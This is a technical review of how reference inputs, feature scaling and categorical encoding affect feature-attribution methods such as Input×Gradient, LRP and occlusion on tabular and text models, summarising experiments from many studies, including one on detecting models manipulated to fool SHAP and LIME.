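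## What experiments on tabular data show

A table of loan applicants mixes units such as years, euros and numbers of missed payments. It usually also contains categories, such as region, that have to be coded as numbers, and many of its columns are correlated. It has no equivalent of a black image, because a row of zeros would describe an applicant aged zero with no income, living in the region coded 0.

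Two studies directly varied the reference input on tabular data, but they tested Integrated Gradients and related methods. Ren and colleagues ran Input×Gradient, LRP and occlusion on tabular data but did not compare references. Other evidence on these three methods comes from experiments that changed the scaling of the data, the input or the model.

### Varying the reference

In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) trained a small ReLU network on applications for home-equity credit lines, released by the credit-scoring company FICO, to predict whether applicants would fall 90 days behind on their payments. For each applicant, they computed many attributions with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, changing only the reference. The table gives the standard deviation of one applicant's attributions across the references.

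| Set of references | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Random values within each feature's range | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Applicants on the decision boundary (predicted risk of 50%) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The ten most similar applicants on the boundary | 0.001 | 0.000 |

These figures are too coarse to show much about the size of the effect, but Modarres and colleagues report that changing the reference can alter an explanation as much as changing the applicant's actual profile. The spread was narrower on the boundary. This is partly expected, because ten references that resemble the same applicant also resemble one another, and similar references tend to give similar attributions. Entropy, a second measure, gave a less clear result. For Integrated Gradients, it fell slightly from 0.121 in the first set to 0.115 in the second, then rose to 0.192.

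They also looked for a reference that would make sense to a lender. The network gave the average applicant a risk of 59% and an applicant with no credit history a risk of 100%. A predicted risk of 80% is therefore 30 percentage points above the risk of an applicant on the boundary and 21 above that of the average applicant, but 20 below that of the applicant with no history. Under completeness, the features must raise the risk overall in the first two explanations and lower it in the third.

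*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn et al., 2021) compared six kinds of reference input on five datasets: sensor readings of human activity, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam emails, and records of criminal defendants (COMPAS). The datasets had between 11 and 561 features. The study applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP to networks with one hidden layer, and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, to a support vector machine.

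They scored a reference by how much the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell in a deletion test that replaced features with random noise.

| Reference | How it is chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same fixed value for every input | Competitive |
| Expectation | Averages over a sample of training rows | Good |
| Gaussian | The input plus random noise | Good |
| Blurred | The input smoothed across neighbouring columns | Almost the same as constant |
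| Uniform | Random values within each feature's range | Often little better than random |
| Maximum distance | The data row furthest from the input | Often little better than random |

No reference was best everywhere. Haug and colleagues suggest that references work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. This fits the poor results for uniform values and for the most distant row, which may be an outlier. It fits the Gaussian reference less well, because that reference is centred on the input being explained rather than the data.

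The good result for the constant reference gives little support for choosing zero either. They had standardised the continuous columns, so a constant of zero would be the training mean in those columns. They used integer codes for categories, and they warn that zero does not mean "missing" there, because in a column with the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3 it is one of the categories.

The test measures the quality of attributions, not how much they change between references. Two references could produce equally steep falls in F1 but rank the features differently. Haug and colleagues also caution that such tests do not account for interactions between features.

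### What zero means after scaling

How a column is scaled determines the reference input for Input×Gradient and LRP's basic rule. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the predicted risk for each year of age, and the ages in the training data range from 18 to 90 with a mean of 40. The table shows the score that age receives for a 50-year-old applicant.

| Scaling | What zero stands for | Score for age |
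|---|---|---|
| None | Age 0 | 0.50 |
| Division by the largest absolute value (max-abs) | Age 0 | 0.50 |
| Stretching the column to run from 0 to 1 (min-max) | Age 18, the youngest applicant | 0.32 |
| Standardisation (z-score) | Age 40, the mean | 0.10 |

The predictions are the same in all four rows. Published comparisons scale their data differently, so "Input×Gradient" results from two papers may involve different references. For example, *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, used min-max scaling, so its Input×Gradient scores compare each applicant with the lowest value in every column.

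Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested how feature scaling affects attributions, using synthetic data. They tested Input×Gradient and three LRP rules (basic, epsilon and alpha-beta) but not occlusion. The target was a sum of 12 separate effects plus noise, so they knew how much each feature contributed. For each setting, they trained ReLU networks on 200 such datasets, with features unscaled, standardised or max-abs scaled. They then correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects across 1,000 test rows.

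When the effects were linear, Input×Gradient and LRP's basic and epsilon rules did almost as well as methods with an explicit reference. They did much worse when the effects had kinks or jumps, especially without scaling or with max-abs scaling. The networks were about equally accurate with no scaling, max-abs scaling and standardisation (for linear effects, they explained 91% to 92% of the variance), so a worse model is unlikely to be the cause. Koenen and Wright suspect the cause is the Taylor approximation, which gets less accurate the further the input is from zero. Standardisation puts zero in the middle of the data. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did well even on unscaled data when the feature means were the reference. LRP's alpha-beta rule did little better than guessing on non-linear effects.

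### Turning categories into numbers

Software can store a variable with three possible regions in several ways. One-hot encoding creates a yes/no column for each region. Dummy encoding leaves out one of these columns, so zeros in the remaining columns mean the omitted region. Label encoding uses one column with the codes 0, 1 and 2.

Suppose living in the north lowers a linear model's output by 1, living in the centre leaves it unchanged and living in the south raises it by 1. The table gives the Input×Gradient score for region, summed over the columns that encode region.

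| Encoding | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, weights −1, 0 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| One-hot, weights 0, 1 and 2, constant lowered by 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dummy, north omitted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dummy, south omitted | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Label, codes 0, 1 and 2 from north to south | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All five models make the same predictions. With dummy encoding, the omitted region is the reference, and its residents always get a score of zero. One-hot encoding also has a reference. Its columns always add up to 1, so subtracting a fixed amount from the constant and adding it to all three weights changes no prediction, and training determines the reference without anyone choosing it. Occlusion gives the same scores if it sets all the region columns to zero.

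In the simulations by Koenen and Wright, one-hot encoding generally gave the most accurate attributions, and the methods that compare with zero did worse with label encoding. The networks also explained less of the variance with label encoding (37%, against 48% with one-hot encoding, for 12 categories), so some of the loss in accuracy may come from the network rather than the attribution method. The alpha-beta rule again performed close to chance with dummy encoding.

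Their correlations would not show the differences in the region table, because every row rises by 1 from north to centre and by 1 again from centre to south. An applicant who asks whether region mattered more than income would notice these differences. Hwang and colleagues found that how race is encoded can likewise change its SHAP importance.

### Why methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists who use attributions, and 84% said that they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. From the interviews, they developed measures of agreement between two attributions of the same prediction. These include the share of top features that both attributions have in common, with or without requiring the same sign and rank, and the correlation between the full rankings. By these measures,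 popular methods often ranked different features highest on real datasets.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a network classified a patient as diabetic, and four methods each gave a different explanation. The patient's body mass index of 31.3 counted towards diabetes according to Integrated Gradients but against it according to SHAP. A difference in reference inputs could by itself cause this reversal, since 31.3 is far above zero but not necessarily above the dataset average.

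Koenen and Wright argue that references are the main cause of such disagreement. They repeated the comparison with a network trained on COMPAS to predict reoffending within two years, and also found that rankings for individual people disagreed. But when they compared each feature's scores across people, all the methods except the plain gradient ones correlated strongly.

A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model adds two features whose averages are 0 and 2.

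| Applicant | Scores relative to zero | Scores relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| (1.5, 3) | (1.5, 3) | (1.5, 1) |

Changing the reference lowers the second feature's score by 2 for both applicants. Its old and new scores are therefore perfectly correlated across applicants, but each applicant's top feature changes.

This explanation is exact if the model adds up separate feature effects, as in Koenen and Wright's simulations. If features interact, changing the reference no longer shifts every row's score by the same amount. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, moving the occlusion reference for x₁ from 0 to r lowers its score by r · x₂, which depends on the other feature. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they tested neither interactions nor correlated features, so the choice of reference may explain less of the disagreement in real tabular data.

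### When the answer key asks another question

Some studies try to settle disagreements by comparing attributions with a model's weights. Agarwal and colleagues did this for logistic regression, which has one weight per feature. Of the three methods in this report, they tested only Input×Gradient. On the FICO home-equity data, its average overlap with the features that have the largest weights was 0.205, barely above the 0.149 for random scores. Integrated Gradients scored a perfect 1.000.

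Input×Gradient loses points mostly because the benchmark compares its attributions with the weights wᵢ alone. Apart from a factor common to all features, the method gives wᵢxᵢ for this model, which is each feature's contribution relative to zero and therefore includes the applicant's value xᵢ. Integrated Gradients would normally lose points too, but the experiment used a version that doesn't multiply by the distance from the reference. This version gives an average gradient, which is proportional to the weights whatever the reference.

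Rawal and colleagues object that treating the model's weights as the correct explanation rewards giving every applicant the same explanation. They add that most of these measures use only ranks and signs. On those measures, an explanation would therefore score the same for a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 as for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature hardly matters in the first model.

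Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require knowing the correct attributions. They added small random noise to the highest-scoring features and measured the change in the predicted probability. For a neural network trained on census incomes, noise on Input×Gradient's top features changed the probability by 0.071 on average, compared with 0.230 for plain gradients and 0.069 for randomly chosen features. But on a German credit dataset, Input×Gradient did better than plain gradients, with 0.065 against 0.056.

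Adding small amounts of noise tests how sensitive the output is near the applicant's current values, which is what a gradient measures. Because this doesn't test the effect of setting a feature to zero, a saturated feature can score poorly no matter how much it contributed.

### Small changes to the input

To measure stability, Agarwal and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to each input and kept the copies whose predicted class did not change. For each copy, they divided the proportional change in the attribution by the proportional change in the input, then took the largest ratio. The table gives results for neural networks on a logarithmic scale, where lower values mean more stable attributions.

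| Dataset | Input×Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 3.19 | 2.16 | 11.80 | 11.77 | 12.84 |
| COMPAS | 4.99 | 3.59 | 10.55 | 15.23 | 13.11 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 4.59 | 3.63 | 9.94 | 9.77 | 11.47 |
| Framingham heart study | 5.09 | 4.11 | 16.77 | 26.56 | 11.76 |

Input×Gradient is far more stable here than SHAP or LIME, most likely because those two rely on random samples. Dividing a small sampling error by a tiny change in the input gives a very large ratio.

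But this kind of stability doesn't measure how much the scores depend on the reference. In the running example, the Input×Gradient scores before and after centring would both do very well in this test, although they differ on which feature matters.

In an earlier test of this kind, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*) searched the neighbourhood of each input for the point where the attribution changed most relative to the distance moved. On tabular data, they tested only LIME and SHAP, mostly with random forests, and found that nearly identical inputs could have very different explanations. They left out the other methods because, they said, these need access to gradients or activations, but occlusion needs neither. They tested Input×Gradient, epsilon-LRP and occlusion on images of handwritten digits, where occlusion's explanations were among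 those that changed most visibly under noise.

Even for LIME and SHAP, the results on tables are hard to interpret. The output of a random forest changes in steps, so an abrupt change in an attribution may be correct when the input crosses one. Categorical features, such as region or type of criminal charge, also can't be changed by small amounts. For COMPAS, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore compared pairs of similar people from the test data. This avoids impossible inputs but finds only the instabilities that lie between real cases.

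### Models with known answers

Because it is uncertain what a trained model has learned, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small networks by hand, each with one known behaviour. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary network on a similar dataset. On tabular data, they tested Input×Gradient but neither LRP nor occlusion. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions against the known answers.

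| Behaviour | Input×Gradient, built network | Input×Gradient, trained network | Integrated Gradients, built network | Integrated Gradients, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| A category changes another feature's weight | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.953 | 0.000 | 0.345 |
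| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.034 |

The OR result is especially relevant to categorical data because each input is always −1 (false) or +1 (true). The trained network reproduced the correct outputs almost perfectly, but Input×Gradient's error was about 50 times larger on the built network than on the trained one. As with the DNA sequences described earlier, two networks can give the same output for every possible row and still have different derivatives. Occlusion that replaces one valid category with another would avoid this problem, because it uses only the outputs at valid rows.

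The known answers also depend on a reference. For most of the tables, Lee and colleagues define a feature's correct score as the change in output when zero replaces its value, which is occlusion with a reference of zero. They included the test in which zero matters because a heart rate of zero is highly informative, and they say a good method should give it a nonzero score. But replacing zero with zero changes nothing, so the correct score under their definition is exactly zero, and a method has no error in this test only if it also gives the feature a score of zero.

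For features that interact, the benchmark's answer key also depends on the order in which features are removed. Suppose a model multiplies salary by 1 for young people (coded as 0) and by 3 for old people (coded as 1). For an old person with a salary of 2, the output is 6. The benchmark removes the salary first, so the salary gets 6 and the age group gets 0. The Shapley values are 4 and 2, and occlusion with zero gives 6 and 4. In the test where one feature cancels another, the benchmark instead removes the category first. Shapley sampling's error of 0.073 on the interaction test may only mean that it divides the interaction differently from the answer key.

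Tests with known answers are more decisive for finding software errors. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network built so that some features had no effect on the predicted probabilities. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. Moving the step to the right point reduced the error to zero.

### Correlated columns and impossible rows

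Correlated columns make it harder to know the correct attribution, even when researchers generate the data themselves. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are closely correlated with them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model could then be accurate using C and D instead. An attribution to C and D would be correct for that model but would look wrong when compared with the rule that generated the labels. Agarwal and colleagues therefore made the features in their synthetic data independent, which removes the problem but makes the data less like a real table.

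Changing correlated columns separately produces unrealistic rows, which someone can also exploit to hide discrimination. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2019 attack that does this. The manipulated models base their decisions on race or gender for realistic rows but behave differently on the artificial rows that SHAP or LIME generate, so these methods rank a harmless feature as most important.

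The researchers tested whether quality measures could detect the false explanations. They built ten manipulated models from German credit data, COMPAS and data on crime in US communities. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, so the experiment did not test Input×Gradient, LRP or occlusion. The measure that adds noise to the supposedly important feature failed to favour the true explanation in three of the ten cases, and the measure that adds noise to the supposedly unimportant features failed in seven.

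The paper's own measure, AXE, succeeded in all ten cases. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real rows most similar in those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for these rows match its prediction for the person in question. Explanations that named the protected feature scored 0.955 to 1.000, and those that named a decoy scored 0.680 to 0.765.

AXE needs no reference input because it never alters a row. But it measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature can do that without the model using it. If a postcode column corresponded exactly to race, an explanation that named postcode would score as well as one that named race, even if the model ignored postcode. AXE also has the problem of mixed units when an explanation names several features, because recording income in thousands of euros instead of euros can change which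 rows are most similar.

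## What experiments on text show

No word stands for an empty place in a sentence, whereas a column in a table at least has a zero and a mean. Explainers therefore use substitutes, such as a mask token, a padding token, an embedding of zeros or the average embedding. The most direct comparison of these four used Integrated Gradients, which is not one of the three methods covered here, so only some of its findings apply.

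### Four references for the same texts

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues computed attributions for BERTAgent, a version of the language model RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses goals and the ability to reach them. They used 4,735 tweets and sentences and changed only the reference. They measured how much the model's output changed when they removed the words with the highest attributions, and when they kept only those words.

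| Reference | Removal tests | Output at the reference | Error in approximating the integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | Among the best | Closest to zero at nearly all text lengths | Low |
| Mask token | Worst | Further from zero | Lowest |
| Padding token | Among the best | High for long texts | High |
| Mean embedding | Among the best | Highest for long texts | High |

The differences in the removal tests were small, although the mask token's disadvantage was statistically significant. Aghababaei and colleagues settled on the zero embedding.

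Like the deletion test by Haug and colleagues on tabular data, these tests do not show how much the attributions changed. An output near zero at the reference conveniently makes the scores add up to the model's output, but it doesn't show that the model treats the reference as missing text.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) used the same criterion and reached the opposite conclusion. With mask tokens as the reference, its model's output fell from 1.36 for one token to 0.05 for 25 tokens and 0.07 for 100. With padding tokens, the outputs were 1.40, 0.80 and 1.12, so the paper recommends the mask. The same criterion can therefore lead to different references for different models.

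With Input×Gradient, choosing a reference other than zero can change the ranking of the words, as can moving the zero point of the embedding space. We can't infer the size of this effect from the results for Integrated Gradients, because that method also averages the gradients along a different line for each reference. Those results are even less informative about occlusion, because Integrated Gradients starts from a text with every word missing, while occlusion typically removes one word at a time. LRP's basic rule has no reference to set.

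### References for models that write text

Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right and learn by predicting the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such a model never learns to treat any token, zero embedding or padding as missing information. The paper uses the mask token as the reference because its own model was trained with mask tokens throughout. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also prefers a mask token, arguing that it removes a word's meaning without creating unrealistic inputs. This claim is hard to accept for any model that never learned what the token means.

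Even a mask used in training may not be neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) studied diffusion language models, which write by filling in masks over several rounds. When the researchers added 50 extra masks to the input, the gradients of the predicted answer were markedly larger with respect to those masks than to the actual words. In one family of models, performance did not drop by a corresponding amount, so a large gradient does not prove that the extra masks changed the answer.

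When a model generates text, each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an explainer must also choose whether to replace those words in the reference or keep them. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The model predicts "noir" partly from "black" and partly from "Le chien est", which it has already written.

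Nguyen compared two references for Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, using its answers to 120 factual questions. One reference set every token to zero, and the other kept the tokens that the model had already written. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 and shared 56% of their top five tokens. Some of this disagreement may be numerical error, because OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the selection can change abruptly along the line from the reference to the input. On 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores differed from the total that completeness requires by a median of 47%, even with 200 points along the line.

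This problem cannot affect Input×Gradient, because the method takes all its derivatives at the actual input. Keeping the French words in the reference therefore sets their scores to zero and leaves the prompt's scores unchanged. Occlusion behaves the same way if it replaces one token at a time.

The choice of output affects the two gradient methods differently. Nguyen found a correlation of 0.57 between the rankings for a token's logit and its log-probability, and 0.47 between those for its log-probability and its probability. With Input×Gradient, the log-probability and probability rankings would be identical, because at any single point the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability.

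### Changing the replacement in occlusion and Input×Gradient

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same share of randomly chosen tokens each way and measured how often the models still classified the text correctly. Accuracy was highest when they blocked attention to the tokens or replaced them with mask tokens. Since the amount of missing text was the same, the other methods must have disturbed the models in some additional way. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of replacement changes occlusion scores.

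*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) comes closer to testing Input×Gradient with a stated reference. The researchers used a language model trained on protein sequences and multiplied each token's gradient by the difference between its embedding and that of the mask. They then masked the 5% of tokens whose scores suggested that masking them would best move a chosen property of the protein in the desired direction. The average effect was 0.0435, compared with 0.0459 when they chose the tokens by occlusion and 0.0187 when they used the gradient alone. Multiplying the gradient by the difference was around 100 times faster than occlusion. With a shared reference, these two methods can therefore be nearly interchangeable in practice, at least for this model and task.

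### Two older comparisons

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested all three methods. For occlusion, they tried both deleting words and replacing their embeddings with zeros. In one task, they shuffled sentences from newsgroup posts, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify the topic of each group. A method scored a hit if the word it ranked most relevant came from a post on the predicted topic. In the other task, a network read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. When the prediction was correct, a method scored a hit if it ranked the subject most relevant.

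The table gives the share of hits for two networks that read word by word (GRU and LSTM) and for a convolutional network (CNN), which was used only in the first task.

| Method | Topic, GRU | Topic, LSTM | Topic, CNN | Subject, GRU | Subject, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, zero embedding | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
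| Occlusion, deletion | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Random word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Zero embeddings did better than deletion in the verb task, probably because deleting a word damages the grammar that the network needs. But on restaurant reviews, deletion did better for the LSTM (0.85 against 0.74). So neither replacement is better in general, even for the same type of network.

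The number of words removed together also mattered. When Poerner and colleagues replaced seven words at a time with zeros and averaged the effects, the LSTM's topic score rose from 0.60 to 0.74, but the GRU's subject score fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods across tasks and networks. On the CNN, LRP did no better than Input×Gradient, as expected from their equivalence in ReLU networks. Its advantage on the LSTM depends on another choice, which is how to treat the gates (units that control how much information passes through). Poerner and colleagues treated them as fixed weights that receive no relevance. Ancona and colleagues treated them differently in an earlier test on film reviews, and there LRP did worse than Input×Gradient and occlusion.

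Counting hits also assumes that the network uses certain words. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, but finding it does not count as a hit.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested Input×Gradient and occlusion, but not LRP, on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. They found that gradient methods did best. Their overall score combines five measures, including agreement with words that people had marked as important and a test that removes words by replacing them with mask tokens. The table gives the results for BERT; higher is better.

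| Method | Inference between two sentences | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Input×Gradient, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Occlusion, zero | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they combine the numbers in a word's embedding into one score. Using the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, takes Input×Gradient from worse than occlusion to better on two of the three tasks.

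The mean is the signed sum divided by the length of the embedding, so it ranks words exactly as the sum does. This weakens Atanasova and colleagues' suspicion that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between words. A more likely explanation is that the L2 norm ignores signs, so positive and negative products no longer cancel. The norm therefore also gives a high score to a word that counts against the prediction. Poerner and colleagues attribute their poor results with the L2 norm of the plain gradient to this; it scored 0.25 on the LSTM's topic task. Unlike the signed sum, the norm of the products also depends on the arbitrary axes of the embedding space.

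Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their networks were tiny by today's standards. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison, tested eight methods, including Input×Gradient but not LRP or occlusion, on film reviews with the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. Plain gradients were best on two faithfulness measures, and DeepLIFT and LIME on one each. SHAP agreed most with the words people had marked. Input×Gradient did not come first on any measure.

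Few of these comparisons check whether the replacement used in the removal test affects the result. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) checked this for a new family of gradient methods on LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers first replaced tokens with zero embeddings, then repeated the whole test with padding tokens. One of their methods was still best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and on LLaMA and Qwen the ranking relative to the older methods stayed the same. This supports the ranking of the methods, but the test did not change the attributions.

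### Word pieces, grammar and context

Language models often split words into pieces. RoBERTa splits "unmotivated" into three, and Aghababaei and colleagues added the pieces' scores to get one score for the word. This works for Input×Gradient because the sum is still the first-order estimate of the effect of replacing the whole word. Adding the scores can fail for occlusion because the pieces interact. If one of the pieces is "un", removing it leaves a word with the opposite meaning.

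The next word a generative model writes can also consist of several pieces. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explained only the first piece, or the second if the first was empty. The study applied Input×Gradient to the logit but occlusion to the probability, so a difference between the two methods' results could come from the choice of output. For Integrated Gradients, it used the default reference input of the Captum software library.

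Context makes it hard to say what a single word contributes. In the phrase "not lazy", BERTAgent's output depends mostly on "not", although a reader would credit the whole phrase. Aghababaei and colleagues therefore added up the scores of grammatically linked words. They also set scores to zero if their sign disagreed with the overall prediction, and hid those below average. Three psychologists found that the resulting explanations usually marked the right passages, but their judgment applies to the edited scores, which leave out any evidence against the prediction.

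Removing words can also make a sentence ungrammatical. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) warns that this can lead a language model to write erratic text. One version of its method uses GPT-4o mini to replace each word with a neutral one that fits the grammar. The sentences then look normal, but the reference depends on which neutral words a second language model generates.

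### Preferences for certain positions and words

If the labels in a dataset are random, no word should count as evidence for a class. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used this idea to test whether attribution methods favour certain positions or words regardless of meaning. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and gave each a random label. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on these data with ten random seeds each and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest. The six included Input×Gradient but not LRP or occlusion.

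All three of their measures use the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions of top tokens, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

- Bias-cons compares the distributions from different seeds.
- Bias-agg pools the seeds and compares the result with an even spread.
- Bias-attr compares one method with each of the others on the same type of model.

The table shows how far the top tokens were from an even spread over the 20 positions (Bias-agg).

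| Data | Gradient, BERT | Input×Gradient, BERT | Gradient, ModernBERT | Input×Gradient, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 18 or more different punctuation marks | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On full stops and commas, plain gradients favoured certain positions more strongly than Input×Gradient did on the same networks. On the different punctuation marks, the preference for certain positions almost disappeared with ModernBERT under both methods, but ModernBERT favoured particular words more strongly than BERT did. For Input×Gradient on these marks, the distance from an even spread over words was 0.34 with ModernBERT and 0.16 with BERT.

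Kamp and colleagues conclude that some of the bias must come from the methods, since a bias in the model alone would show up equally in all of them. This is right if "bias" includes differences in what the methods measure, since plain gradients and Input×Gradient can both be correct and still pick different tokens. Training on random labels also doesn't guarantee an unbiased model, because the network can learn to react to the first token. If it does, an attribution that favours the first token is faithful.

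The method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position preference in all six combinations of model and dataset. This pattern is partly automatic, so it is not a good reason to treat outliers as wrong. If most methods are close to an even spread across positions, the one furthest from them will usually be far from an even spread too.

In a second experiment, the models learned to recognise texts about causes and effects, with over 98% success. Each text had three sentences, and the researchers used all six orders, so the most important sentence should have appeared equally often in each position. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. The distances between seeds were only 0.03 to 0.15, partly because there were three positions instead of 20.

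### Changed words and retrained models

The remaining experiments test other kinds of stability. They keep the reference the same and change the text or the model.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied occlusion by deletion to BERT, RoBERTa and four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It measured how often random changes to reviews and news articles changed which word had the highest attribution.

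| Change to the text | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | About 3% | About 2% |
| Deleted words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffled words | 69% | 22% |

Across all changes, the top word was different in 47% of cases for the older models and 12.5% for the newer ones. The gap remained among texts whose predicted class stayed the same. The newer models are at least 50 times larger and classify texts by following a prompt, so the study can't show which difference causes the gap.

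The counting method may also exaggerate the gap. As written, the formula compares the position of the top word, so deleting an earlier word could count as a change even if the top word stays the same. If several words tie, the leftmost counts as the top word. A very confident model whose output hardly reacts to any single deletion could therefore look stable because the first word stays on top.

Random synonyms rarely changed the top word, but deliberately searching for harmful substitutions can change attributions much more. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) used a language model to suggest words that fit the context. From the substitutions that left the predicted class unchanged, they chose those that changed the attribution most. In one example, they replaced "press the delete key" with "hit the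 delete key". The classifier still classified the sentence as negative, and its confidence fell only from 99% to 95%, but the correlation between the two attributions was −0.05.

These experiments tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights, so the size of the effect may differ for Input×Gradient, LRP and occlusion. A correlation over so few words can also change a lot when one score changes. As with small changes to images, the classifier itself may be responsible for the effect.

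Li, He and colleagues (2023) say in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* that explanations should be stable across functionally equivalent models trained from different starting weights. They changed the training to make models less sensitive to small input changes and to match their attention to Integrated Gradients scores. This improved the results of removal tests for several methods, including Input×Gradient, but the explanations then describe the retrained model rather than the original.

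Atanasova and colleagues tested retraining more fairly, because they did not expect every pair of models to give the same explanation. They trained each type of network with five seeds and added untrained networks for comparison. They then checked whether pairs of networks with more different activations also had more different attributions. No method was best for every network, but occlusion did best on the LSTM in all three tasks. A method can pass this test even if zero is the wrong replacement for a word, because the test only measures whether attributions change with the model.

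## Whether a reference input can be chosen on principle

Removal tests tend to favour the reference they use, so experiments alone cannot show which reference is right. Some researchers instead choose a reference based on what it is supposed to do.

### Neutral points on the decision boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a reference should be neutral for the model and must therefore lie on its decision boundary, where the model assigns two classes equal probability. The scores then show which features account for the change from equal probability to the model's prediction.

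Their search starts at an input and picks a random example of the class that the model currently considers less likely. It moves a fraction of the way towards that example, equal to the difference between the predicted probability and 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, it moves 40% of the way. It then repeats this with new examples, usually in shrinking steps, until the probability is close enough to 0.5. Because the search always moves towards real examples, it tends to find parts of the boundary that lie among the data.

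But the boundary has many points, since a probability of 0.5 is only one condition on d features. Suppose that in the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), a lender refuses applicants whose output exceeds 1. Every point where the features add up to 2 is then on the boundary. For the applicant (2, 1), Integrated Gradients and occlusion both give these scores:

| Boundary reference | First feature | Second feature |
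|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −1 |

Morasso and colleagues would choose (1.5, 0.5), because they recommend the boundary point closest to the input, provided that it lies within the data. Unlike a straight line from the closest point to the input, a line from a more distant point can cross the boundary again, and Integrated Gradients then mixes gradients from several parts of the boundary. In their experiments, the closest point gave only positive scores, while distant points gave both positive and negative scores.

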